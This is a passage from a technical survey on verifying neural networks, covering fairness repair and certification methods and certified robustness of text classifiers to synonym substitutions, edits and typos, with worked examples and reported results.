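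In CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry build fairness into training with a regulariser, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises. The local version penalises the worst loss among people similar to each training record. The global version penalises an upper bound, over the whole domain, on the difference between the joined network's two scores. Khedr and Shoukry prove that the trained network is fair if this bound reaches zero. However, they compute the bound without requiring the two people to be similar, so it can reach zero only if everyone receives the same score. Any useful model must therefore be certified by a verifier after training.

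The global regulariser still made networks much easier to certify. On the Adult data, with only the protected attribute allowed to differ, the certified share of partitions rose from 1.77% to 97.86%, while accuracy fell from 84.55% to 82.33%. The regulariser's weight must be chosen carefully. On the German data, with small numerical differences allowed, a weight of 0.01 gave a certified share of 95.06% and an accuracy of 73.00%. A weight of 0.05 certified every partition, but accuracy fell to 66.33%, lower than it would be if everyone were approved. Khedr and Shoukry also report the share of people who receive the positive label, because a network can appear fair by giving almost everyone the same label. In one test on law school data, that share fell from 21.5% to 9.1%.

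### ProF: repairing an existing network

ProF, which Ma and colleagues first presented in November 2025, repairs an already trained network. It needs the network's weights, a repair set of 100 training records, and another 100 to 500 labelled records to preserve accuracy. It does not need the full training set, which the buyer of a third-party model may not have.

The first stage works on the features, the outputs of the last hidden layer. For each person in the repair set, ProF computes an interval for each feature, wide enough to contain that feature's value for everyone similar to that person. If all the intervals shrank to single points, similar people would have identical features and therefore identical scores. ProF runs 200 rounds of gradient descent to narrow the intervals while keeping the ordinary classification loss low. This reduces the bias but does not prove that any of it is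 gone.

The second stage changes the last layer, which computes the score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. A mixed-integer programme looks for the smallest total change to the weights and the constant such that, for each person in the repair set,

the lowest score among similar people is at least 0, or the highest is below 0

One yes-or-no variable per person records which of the two conditions applies. There are therefore 100 such variables, however large the network is.

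Plain intervals would make this stage change the weights more than necessary, so ProF describes the features with a linear relaxation. The programme then multiplies unknown weight changes by unknown features, which a linear solver cannot handle. ProF removes these products using linear programming duality, which rewrites the lowest score as the maximum of another problem in which variables multiply only known constants.

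Ma and colleagues illustrate the benefit on the two-input network that served earlier to compare bounding methods, with output y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. Here x₁ is the protected attribute, with values from 0 to 8, and x₂ may vary between −1 and 1. The score is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1), so two similar people receive different labels. The smallest repair depends on how tightly the method bounds the features:

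| Bounds on the features | Lowest score before repair | Both weights after repair | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.8 | −0.036 | 0.129 |
| Triangular relaxation | −0.96 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| Exact set | −0.6 | −0.0625 | 0.075 |

All three repairs make the network approve everyone in this small domain, but repairs that use tighter bounds need less change. On real networks, Ma and colleagues found that repairs based on the relaxation preserved more accuracy than repairs based on intervals.

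The programme always has a solution, since setting every last-layer weight to zero gives everyone the same score. A repair that is provably fair on the repair set is therefore always possible in principle, but its usefulness depends on how much accuracy the classifier loses and whether the repair helps people outside that set.

### What ProF proves and what it measures

The proof covers the 100 people in the repair set and everyone similar to them. If similar people can differ only in gender, and gender has two values, the proof covers at most 200 inputs, which could be checked by running the network on each one. The proof is therefore more useful when ordinary attributes may also vary.

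Ma and colleagues measured the effect on other people by testing. Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, they counted how often an input had a similar counterpart with a different label. The table gives the averages for ProF and GRFT, the best earlier repair method on these measures.

| Inputs tested | Unfair before repair | After GRFT | After ProF | Reduction by GRFT | Reduction by ProF |
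|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full datasets | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% | 71.44% | 95.93% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% | 72.67% | 93.16% |

The second row is an estimate from a sample, although Ma and colleagues describe it as an improvement over the entire input space. For the German network, ProF left no unfair inputs among the 100,000 tested. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with unfair treatment of 0.003% of the domain, or about 13 billion of its 435 trillion inputs.

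Programs that search for unfair inputs are a harder test than random sampling. Four such programs found, on average, 5% to 16% as many unfair inputs after repair as before. The results varied widely, and one program found 74% as many for race on the Adult data.

ProF took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.27 percentage points, compared with 3.32 for GRFT. Simple retraining on copies of the records with a changed protected attribute reduced accuracy by only 1.81 points, but removed much less of the unfairness. On the German data, ProF reduced accuracy to 69.67%, again about what approving everyone would achieve, so the perfect fairness scores there may be partly trivial.

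ProF changes only the weights, so the owner can check the repaired network with FairQuant or another verifier, which would replace the sampled estimate with a proven share of the domain. Another repair tool, FaVeR, uses verification during the repair. *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes how FaVeR repeatedly finds highly sensitive neurons and adjusts their weights, guided by counterexamples.

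### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

Zhang and Sun start with a provably fair network and try to preserve its fairness through every step of training, so that the finished model needs no verification. They used Fairify to prove six initial networks fair, which took 2 to 38 minutes each.

These proofs are easy because the initial weights are close to zero. Zhang and Sun suggest values of e⁻¹⁰ or −e⁻¹⁰, about 0.000045 in size. With weights that small, the constant in the last layer determines the label, so every input receives the same one. The initial network for the Adult data has an accuracy of 75.4%, about what a model would score by predicting an income below $50,000 for everyone.

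Training then uses randomised response. Each time the algorithm processes a record, it keeps the true value of the protected attribute with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other k − 1 values at random. If γ = 0, all k values are equally likely and the attribute is pure noise. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the attribute's expected effects on the relevant weights cancel out.

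For example, suppose a model's score is v·x + w·s, where s is −1 for women and 1 for men, and w starts at 0, so that sex has no effect. Suppose also that the training data contain an approved man and a rejected woman who are otherwise identical. Ordinary training on this pair raises w, and men then score higher than women. If the algorithm instead sets s to −1 or 1 at random with equal probability, the increases and decreases in w cancel on average.

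However, they rarely cancel exactly in a batch of 64 records. If w ends up at 0.001, a man and a woman with the same x receive different labels whenever v·x lies between −0.001 and 0.001, so training that is fair on average can produce a model with counterexamples.

The main theorem states that after one update the network is "expected to be individually fair". Its proof uses a linear approximation that is accurate only for small updates. A separate inequality limits the probability that a random update exceeds a given size, and larger samples reduce that probability but not to zero. Zhang and Sun's conclusion that the trained network is guaranteed to be fair does not follow, because small errors can remain after each of the roughly 40,000 updates in a 100-epoch run on the Adult data.

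The argument also assumes at the start that the initial network gives two similar people exactly the same score, but Fairify proves only that they receive the same label. A network with all weights at zero would give them the same score, but Zhang and Sun note that such a network can hardly learn.

Changing the protected attribute altered none of the trained networks' predictions on the test data, for any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. Accuracy was on average 0.7 points lower than with ordinary training, but 4.8 points lower on the COMPAS data. A 100-epoch run on the Adult data took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training, while the method of Ruoss and colleagues took 497 seconds.

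The comparison with other methods may be less reliable. For the law school data, Zhang and Sun give fairness scores of 25.6% for ordinary training and 51.1% for the method of Ruoss and colleagues, who report the same two figures as shares of people with a certificate. If Zhang and Sun copied those figures, the scores are lower bounds, and the true rates of fair treatment may be much higher.

An owner who wants certainty can verify the trained network or always give it the same value for the protected attribute. After this kind of training, fixing the value should reduce accuracy only slightly, because the network has learned to make little use of the attribute.

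### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Access needed | Reported time | Accuracy lost | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified representations | training data, encoder and classifier | 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person | usually 3 points or less, at worst 6 | each certified person and everyone similar |
| LASSI | training images and a generative model | up to 6 seconds per image | under 1 point for the smile classifier | each certified image and its line of variants, with stated confidence |
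| CertiFair, global version | training data | training plus a verifier run on every partition | 2 to 8 points | every partition the verifier certifies |
| ProF | network weights and 200 to 600 records | 18 seconds | 2.3 points on average | 100 people and everyone similar to them |
| Correct-by-construction | training data | 2% more than ordinary training | 0.7 points on average | the initial network only |

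The accuracy figures come from different datasets and similarity rules, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The choice usually depends first on whether an organisation controls training and how much data it has. An organisation that bought its network and holds only a few hundred records can use ProF, but not the methods that train from scratch. One that controls training and must justify individual decisions may prefer certified representations, because it can try to compute a certificate for each applicant as they apply. It also needs a procedure, such as human review, for applicants who don't get a certificate.

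Using CertiFair and then verifying the network is the most direct of these methods for getting a guarantee over the whole domain, provided the network is small enough for the verifier. If people who differ slightly in continuous attributes count as similar, the decision-boundary problem rules out that guarantee for any model that uses those attributes. The model's owner can then get only certificates around particular people or a bound on how much the score can change.

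## Stating which word substitutions must not change the answer

A robustness proof for a text classifier, like a fairness proof, starts with a decision about which inputs count as similar. The usual rule for text is that each word may give way to one of a few listed words with a similar meaning. These words form its substitution set. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, write S(x, i) for the set at position i of a text x, and count the original word as a member. The perturbation set then contains

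every text x̃ of the same length as x, with x̃ᵢ in S(x, i) at each position i

Such replacements can change the decisions of ordinary classifiers. Jia and colleagues trained one model that classified a film review as negative when it contained "I've finally found a movie worse than", but as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

The number of variants is the product of the sizes of the sets, so it grows exponentially with the length of the text. A review with ten options at each of 31 positions has 10³¹ variants. In IMDB, a standard dataset of film reviews, the median number of variants per review is also 10³¹, and the maximum is 10²⁷¹.

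### How researchers build the sets

A space of word vectors is one common source of candidates. Ordinary word vectors place words that appear in similar sentences close together, even opposites such as "good" and "bad". Counter-fitting corrects this by pulling known synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. Jia and colleagues take the eight nearest neighbours of each word in a counter-fitted space and drop those beyond a distance limit. They use this space only to choose the substitutions, and their classifiers represent the text with a different set of vectors.

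A near neighbour may still not fit the sentence. Jia and colleagues therefore use a language model, which estimates how probable a text is, and reject any replacement that lowers the text's log-probability by more than a set amount. They adapted both steps from an earlier attack program, which changed one word at a time and recomputed the options after each change. One replacement could therefore make another possible, and a word replaced several times could end up far from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues instead compute every set of allowed replacements from the original text and allow one replacement per position, which gives the verifier a fixed property to prove. They test each replacement separately, however, so several acceptable replacements may still make a strange sentence together.

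Huang and colleagues instead took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and filtered them by part of speech so that, for example, a noun could not replace a verb. They also limited how many words could change at once. For their film-review sentences, the largest perturbation set had 49 texts with one change allowed, 674 with two and 5,136 with three. A computer can check all 5,136 by running the classifier on each, without a verifier. Because papers differ in their synonym lists and in how many changes they allow, two models described as "robust to synonym substitution" may have passed very different tests.

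### Why merging synonyms fails

If a classifier used the same vector for every word in a substitution set, no replacement could affect its answer. Jia and colleagues tested this approach by grouping each word with its substitutes, their substitutes and so on. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that could not tell these words apart would be useless for reviews. Of the words outside the group, 79% had no substitutes at all, so merging would not have affected them.

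A classifier can't reasonably be required to keep its label after every single replacement in every text, because small changes in meaning can add up to a large one. A chain of replacements from "good" to "terrible" would force the classifier to give "a good film" and "a terrible film" the same label. The same problem makes ε-fairness impossible at a decision boundary. Text verifiers therefore usually prove a local property, which covers the replacements in one given text but not further replacements of the new words.

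### From a list of words to a region

Bound-propagation methods need a continuous region of vectors as input, not a list of words. The region must contain the vector of every allowed word, but it also contains points that match no word. Its shape determines how much these extra points loosen the bounds.

Suppose a text consists of one word, which may be either of two synonyms. The original word has the vector (1, 0) and its synonym has the vector (0, 1). The classifier computes the score

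u₁ + u₂ − 0.5

and picks the positive class when the score is at least 0. Both words score 0.5, so the replacement cannot change the label. Whether a verifier can prove this depends on the region:

| Region | Lowest score | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull: the line segment between the two words | 0.5 | yes |
| Box: both coordinates between 0 and 1 | −0.5, at (0, 0) | no |
| Ball around the original word, just large enough to reach the synonym | −1.5, at (0, −1) | no |
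| Ball of radius 0.3 around the original word | 0.08 | yes, but the synonym is outside |

The box fails because its two coordinates can vary independently. Its lowest point, (0, 0), is a counterexample for the box but not for the text, since no allowed word has that vector. A verifier that is complete for the box can therefore be incomplete for the list of words.

The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains all the words. A linear function reaches its minimum over a hull at one of the corners, and each corner is a real word. Huang and colleagues use this to avoid constructing the hull. They pass each corner through the network's first layer and record the lowest and highest value of every neuron. Later layers use ordinary interval bounds, so the hull offers an advantage only in the first layer.

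A box can do equally well if its axes suit the words. In the example, let v₁ = u₁ + u₂ and v₂ = u₁ − u₂. The two words move to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the score becomes v₁ − 0.5. Since v₁ equals 1 throughout the new box, the lowest score is 0.5 and the proof succeeds. Jia and colleagues apply a learned transformation to each word's vector before computing the box, so that training can find suitable axes.

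The ball differs from the other shapes because the analyst usually chooses its radius ε directly, without a list of synonyms. Much of the work on transformers, the networks behind modern language models, uses such balls. As the last row of the table shows, a proof over a small ball may cover no word besides the original.

### Limiting the number of changed words

A box around each word lets every word in the text change at once. If the specification allows only δ changes, this covers far too much. Huang and colleagues build a tighter region, which they call a simplex, from the M texts that differ from the original in one word. If x₀ is the vector of the whole original text and p₁ to p_M are the vectors of these M texts, the corners of the region are x₀ itself and

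x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀), for m from 1 to M

Each corner other than x₀ moves one word δ times as far as the actual substitution does. A text with δ changed words is the average of the δ corners for those changes, so it lies inside the region. A text with fewer changes is a weighted average of its corners and x₀. The region has only M + 1 corners, although the number of texts inside it grows exponentially with δ.

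For example, suppose a linear classifier gives a ten-word text a score of 0.5. Each word has one synonym, and two words may change.

| Effect of the synonyms on the score | True lowest score | Simplex | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| each lowers it by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| one lowers it by 0.2, the others by 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

In the second row, the simplex includes a point that corresponds to making the most harmful replacement twice, which is impossible in real text. The bound is therefore loose, but it still proves the property.

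The region also shrinks if synonyms have similar vectors. Huang and colleagues verified up to 33.2% more examples with interval bounds when they gave their classifier counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms close together.

### The embedding gap

Many newer systems convert a whole sentence into one vector and classify that. A small edit to the sentence may then move the vector in any direction, and nobody can convert an arbitrary vector back into a sentence to see what it means. A verified region of vectors may therefore contain almost no real sentences, may include some that differ in meaning from the original, and may leave out others that mean the same. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap.

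Casadio and colleagues measured these problems on two tasks in which a small classifier screens questions for a chatbot. It must recognise questions about whether the user is talking to a robot in the first task, and medical questions in the second. The classifier takes as input a sentence vector reduced to 30 numbers. They drew a region around each training question of the relevant kind and recorded how many regions a verifier could prove robust. They then generated new variants of the questions and counted how many fell inside the regions.

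Casadio and colleagues compared cubes of a fixed size with what they call semantic subspaces. To build one, they edit a question in several ways, convert each version into a vector, and draw the smallest box around all the vectors. For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" has six versions with word-level edits, such as a repeated word or a changed tense. The convex hull would fit more closely, but the computation needed to construct it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. Seven points in 30 dimensions give 7¹⁵, or almost five trillion. They instead rotate the box's axes to follow the main directions in which the data vary, as in the two-synonym example.

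In each cell of this table, the first number is for robot questions and the second is for medical questions. The verifier is ERAN, which is sound but incomplete.

| Region around each question | Regions proved | Variants inside any region |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | 0% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Box around edited versions | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

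The smallest cubes have excellent verification results but little practical value, because they contain few variants (10 of 11,209 for medical questions). The semantic boxes better balance verification results against the number of variants contained, particularly for medical questions. Using Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the proportions of semantic boxes proved to 11.69% and 61.57%. Training the classifier against the worst points in such boxes raised these proportions further, to 45.12% and 82.24%.

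The last column counts variants in all regions, including those the verifier could not prove, so 47.67% is not the share of variants covered by a certificate. A later experiment with stronger edits, including rephrasings by the language model Vicuna, counts only variants in verified boxes. In the best results, Marabou proved 21.89% of the boxes for robot questions, and those boxes contained 21.65% of the variants. For medical questions, it proved 73.47% of the boxes, which contained 70.6% of the variants.

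These figures are weak evidence about questions from real users. The medical variants and the boxes came from the same 989 questions and the same kinds of edit. A box contains the versions used to build it, so the share of variants covered will be close to the share of boxes proved, whether or not the boxes capture the meaning of the questions. A better test would use questions that other people wrote independently.

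Casadio and colleagues also looked for embedding errors, which are regions that contain a sentence from the wrong class. They found at most three among the 3,400 regions for robot questions and none for medical ones. In one case, "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", fell inside a region meant for questions about being a robot. If the verifier has proved the region, the classifier is certain to misclassify such a sentence. The low count is encouraging, but it covers only the sentences they tried.

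The tool ANTONIO lets users choose the edits, the sentence embedding and the type of region separately, and produces problems that a verifier can read. In 2024, its developers used it to create the first text benchmark for the annual verification competition. A counterexample to such a problem is a vector, which may not correspond to any sentence.

### Whether the substitutions keep the meaning

A certificate is useful only if the substitutions it covers should not change the answer. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked whether the replacements used in attacks are synonyms by comparing them with WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" matches the sense of "recommend", but "urge" belongs to another sense. One attack program takes its replacements from WordNet without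 checking the sense. It replaced 26,600 words in news texts, only 20.2% of them with a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% with a synonym in the wrong sense.

Neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding space did worse. Chiang and Lee found that the 30 nearest to a word included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the word. These counts rely on WordNet, which is a strict standard because a word it does not list as a synonym may still be acceptable in context. Jia and colleagues also use only eight neighbours and a language-model filter, so their sets are probably better than these figures suggest.

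In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers to rate whether word replacements made by four attack programs preserved the meaning of the surrounding text. The share of replacements that scored above "somewhat agree" ranged from 3% for the program that uses suggestions from a language model to 24% for the one that uses counter-fitted vectors. An attack that changes several words is less likely to preserve the meaning. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, three independent ones are all valid only 1.4% of the time. Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

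Other studies give higher figures, partly because their annotators answered a different question. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged only the sentiment of a text before and after a synonym replacement. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and 71% of the texts that an attack had already altered. This weaker condition is enough for sentiment classification, since "good" and "decent" differ in meaning but both indicate a favourable review. Other tasks are more sensitive to substitutions. Casadio and colleagues note that changing "good" to "best" can affect whether one sentence follows from another. The wording of the question can also affect annotators' answers. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

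People don't reliably choose substitutions that preserve sentiment either. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed words in texts to try to fool a classifier. Independent annotators found that only 58% of the edited texts that changed the classifier's label had kept their original sentiment.

All these studies except Casadio and colleagues' check examined replacements made to fool a classifier, which are likely to be worse than random members of a substitution set. But a certificate has to cover the worst members too. Two annotators checked 290 edited sentences for Casadio and colleagues. Depending on the annotator and the task, they judged that the label still held for 85% to 98% of simple character and word edits and for 70% to 88% of Vicuna's rephrasings. The annotators often disagreed about which sentences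 had changed class.

A substitution that changes a text's meaning can make a certificate misleading. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) gives an example in which an attack replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a film review. If a substitution set allows this, a certificate for the original review proves that the classifier will misjudge the altered one. A classifier that correctly labels the two reviews differently cannot get the certificate and loses certified accuracy. Training against such sets may therefore teach a model to ignore words that matter. If a set instead leaves out a synonym, the certificate is correct but does not cover texts that use it.

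Stricter filters reduce the first problem but worsen the second. After finding the "unconvincing" example, the same paper rejected replacements that changed the part of speech or made the text more than 25% more surprising to a language model, and confirmed in a user study that the rest preserved the label. Hauser and colleagues found that replacements whose vectors were closer to the original word's were more often valid, but a very high similarity threshold also excluded many that people had accepted.

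Language models can now judge the edits directly, but they reject some correct edits and accept some incorrect ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) compared two such judges with human labels on 529 edited pairs of texts. Together, the judges rejected half of the edits that people had labeled correct, partly for poor fluency or other changes in meaning that the labels did not cover. In a separate test with planted errors, one judge alone accepted 58% to 68% of edits that changed the strength of an opinion. Requiring both judges to agree cut this to 18% or less.

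Readers may notice a replacement even when it preserves the meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants identified 60.3% of the attacked texts as altered by a computer. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found synonym replacements hard to detect in academic papers, even when readers knew that someone had tampered with the text. Noticeable replacements make an attack easier to catch, but a classifier should still label an awkward sentence correctly if its meaning is clear.

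### Insertions, deletions and paraphrases

Substitution keeps the number and order of words fixed, so a certificate based on it does not cover a text in which someone adds "really", drops a word, reorders a clause or rephrases the sentence.

Edit-distance certificates cover some of these changes. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies against all three by randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of the input, deletes each element of each copy with probability p, and classifies by majority vote. Suppose a share μ of the copies receives the winning label. After any r edits, that share is still at least

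μ − 1 + pʳ

The random deletions remove all r edited elements with probability pʳ, and what remains could equally have come from the original. The edits can therefore lower the share by at most 1 − pʳ.

With two classes, the edits cannot change the label as long as the bound stays above one half. If μ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the bound is 0.54 after five edits and 0.48 after six, so the certificate covers five edits. But the classifier then receives only about a tenth of the text. With p = 0.5 it receives about half of the text, but a single edit lowers the bound to 0.45, so the certificate covers no edits. The method estimates μ from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

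*CERT-ED* (2024) develops this kind of certificate for text classifiers. It proves that, for a given number of edits, the worst case is all substitutions, so the radius for substitutions also holds for insertions and deletions.

These certificates need no list of synonyms, because they allow any word to replace any other. That suits tasks where changing a few words should never change the answer, but in a short review a single edit can turn "good" into "terrible". Edit distance also doesn't capture paraphrase. Turning "Are you a robot?" into "Am I speaking with a person?" takes five word edits. A certificate that allowed five edits to the first question would also have to cover "What time is it?" and every other sentence of up to five words.

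## Proving and training robustness to word substitutions with intervals

The first proofs that word substitutions cannot change a neural text classifier's answer appeared in September 2019, in papers by Jia and colleagues at Stanford University and by Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London. Both teams used interval bound propagation. On ordinary networks the intervals usually became too wide to prove anything, so both teams also trained their networks to keep the intervals narrow.

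### Interval rules for softmax and products

Jia and colleagues start with a box around the vectors of all the words allowed at a position. Weighted sums and ReLUs follow the same interval rules as in image networks, but text models often multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. For example, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text word by word and stores what it has read as a list of numbers. At each word, it multiplies these numbers by gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old content remains. An attention layer computes a weight for each word, multiplies the word's vector by that weight, and adds up the results.

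Suppose z₁ lies between l₁ and u₁, and z₂ between l₂ and u₂. Their product reaches its extremes at the ends of the two ranges, so

lower bound of z₁z₂ = min(l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂)

upper bound of z₁z₂ = max(l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂)

If z₁ lies between −1 and 2 and z₂ between −3 and 1, the four products of their endpoints are 3, −1, −6 and 2, so z₁z₂ lies between −6 and 3. Attention layers compare two words with a dot product, which is a sum of such products. Adding the lower bounds on the products gives a lower bound on the dot product, and adding the upper bounds gives an upper bound.

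An attention layer computes its weights by applying softmax to the words' scores z₁ to zₘ. The weight of word c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all the words. It is largest when the score of word c is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

upper bound = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ (over j ≠ c) exp(lⱼ))

lower bound = exp(l_c) / (exp(l_c) + Σ (over j ≠ c) exp(uⱼ))

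Both bounds are exact if the scores vary independently, but the next step can introduce error. Suppose an attention layer has two words, each with a score between 0 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both words have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it gives a range from 0.54 to 1.46.

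### Training on the worst case

Training minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Bounds on the class scores also give an upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set. To compute it, Huang and colleagues set the score of the correct class to its lower bound and every other score to its upper bound. Jia and colleagues minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and this worst-case bound:

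(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

For film reviews, they used κ = 0.8. Huang and colleagues used the same mixture and raised the weight of the worst-case term from 0 to 0.75 during training.

For a classifier with two classes and a single score s in favour of the correct one, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose s is 2 for the original text and its lower bound is −1. The ordinary loss is 0.13, the worst-case loss is 1.31, and the mixture at κ = 0.8 is 1.08. Ordinary training would change the network little, since it already classifies the text correctly. Training with the mixed loss would mainly raise the lower bound.

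The bounds depend on the network's weights through simple formulas, so standard gradient descent can minimise the mixture. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

### Widening the intervals gradually

Both terms are hard to minimise together if the intervals have their full width from the start. Jia and colleagues therefore begin with narrow ones. If v is one coordinate of the original word's vector, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of that coordinate in the substitution set, the interval during training is

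from v − ε(v − l) to v + ε(u − v)

The interval is a single point at ε = 0, where training is ordinary, and it covers every allowed word at ε = 1. With v = 0.2, l = −0.8 and u = 0.6, the interval at ε = 0.5 runs from −0.3 to 0.4. An interval with ε below 1 may not contain any of the synonyms, so the final certificates always use ε = 1.

For the convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of neighbouring words, ε rises over the first 40 passes through the data. In the standard schedule κ rises at the same time. To test whether this helps, Jia and colleagues also trained networks with one or both values held constant, and measured certified accuracy on 1,000 reviews that they had set aside for development:

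| Interval width ε | Worst-case weight κ | Word average | Convolutional | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | rising | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| full | rising | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| rising | constant | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| full | constant | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Widening the intervals slowly while keeping κ constant gave the best result for all three networks. The benefit was nine points for the convolutional network but only one point for the LSTM. The worst combination for the other two networks was to use full intervals while slowly raising their weight in the loss, possibly because the network then learns to classify with wide intervals in its first passes and has to undo much of this later.

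### Transforming the word vectors first

The classifiers start from GloVe vectors, a published set of word vectors with 300 numbers each. Jia and colleagues pass each one through a small trainable layer before they compute the box:

new vector = ReLU(A × GloVe vector + b)

How tight the bounds are depends on when the box is computed. In the earlier example, two synonyms had the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinates of each vector add up to 1, but a box computed before the addition allows any sum from 0 to 2.

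The layer can come first because it handles each word separately, so it only has to transform the few words in each substitution set. Once a layer combines several positions, the number of word combinations grows too fast to compute each one.

Without the layer, or with the box computed before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews. Interval training also made the box around a word and its substitutes narrower than in the GloVe space for 78.2% of words, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training, after adjusting for the different scales of the coordinates.

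### Results on film reviews

Jia and colleagues tested their networks on 1,000 reviews from the IMDB dataset. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 60 altered reviews and repeatedly changes and combines them over 40 rounds. For the convolutional network, the results were:

| Training | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
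| Interval | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Data augmentation adds four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data. This did not make the network highly robust, and neither did adding 64 copies, which is unsurprising because a typical review has 10³¹ variants. The augmented network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. For the interval-trained network, the lower and upper bounds differ by only eight of the 1,000 reviews.

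The baseline figures differ between versions of the paper by Jia and colleagues. The abstract in the conference's online archive gives accuracy under attack as 12% for ordinary training and 41% for data augmentation, while the revised paper gives 8% and 35%, which the table uses. Both versions give 75% for interval training.

Training for robustness with intervals lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, from 89% with ordinary training. The interval-trained network reached only 86% on its training data, and making it deeper or wider did not help, so it was not simply memorising the training reviews. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

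Computing all 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. A company could therefore check each text as it arrives, if it knows the correct label or only wants to know whether substitutions could change the network's answer.

When the attack fooled the interval-trained network, the network's confidence in the correct class before the attack had been above 70% in only 14% of cases, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. Successful attacks on the interval-trained network changed only a couple of words, while those on the ordinary network sometimes combined many small changes, 15 in one review.

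Jia and colleagues deleted from every review any word missing from the list of 50,000 words used to find synonyms. Such words have no substitutes, so a network could otherwise be certified by relying on them and ignoring the rest. The certificates behind the 74.2% therefore apply to the classifier together with this deletion step, and anyone deploying the network has to keep the step in place.

The method also worked on a task with shorter texts, in which the network decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Only words in the second sentence could be substituted. A network that sums word vectors reached 75.0% attack accuracy and 72.7% certified accuracy, and one with an attention layer reached 73.7% and 72.4%. Data augmentation came much closer to these attack accuracies than on the earlier task, with 68.5% and 70.8%, but the intervals could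 certify at most 7.7% of those networks' answers. Training with intervals lowered the summing network's clean accuracy from 83% to 79%.

### What a proof adds to an attack

Huang and colleagues chose texts short enough that they could run the network on every variant and measure robust accuracy directly. In their character-level test, the network processes a sentence from a film review one character at a time, and up to three characters may each be replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard. A sentence can have up to 1,436,026 variants.

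| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Adversarial training runs an attack at every step and trains the network on the altered sentence the attack finds. It had the highest accuracy under attack of the methods in the table, but for about half of the test sentences, exhaustive search found a harmful combination of typos that the attack had missed. The network had learned to resist one particular attack, HotFlip, which Huang and colleagues used in both training and testing. In one example, HotFlip found no way to change the prediction for "you've seen them a million times", but misspelling "seen" as "sern" changed it from negative to positive.

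For the interval-trained network, the HotFlip attack and the exhaustive search give the same figure because there were almost no harmful typos for HotFlip to miss. The match is not evidence that HotFlip is a better attack on such networks. The interval proof certified nearly as many sentences as exhaustive search, with far less computation. It also works with four or more typos, where exhaustive search is impractical.

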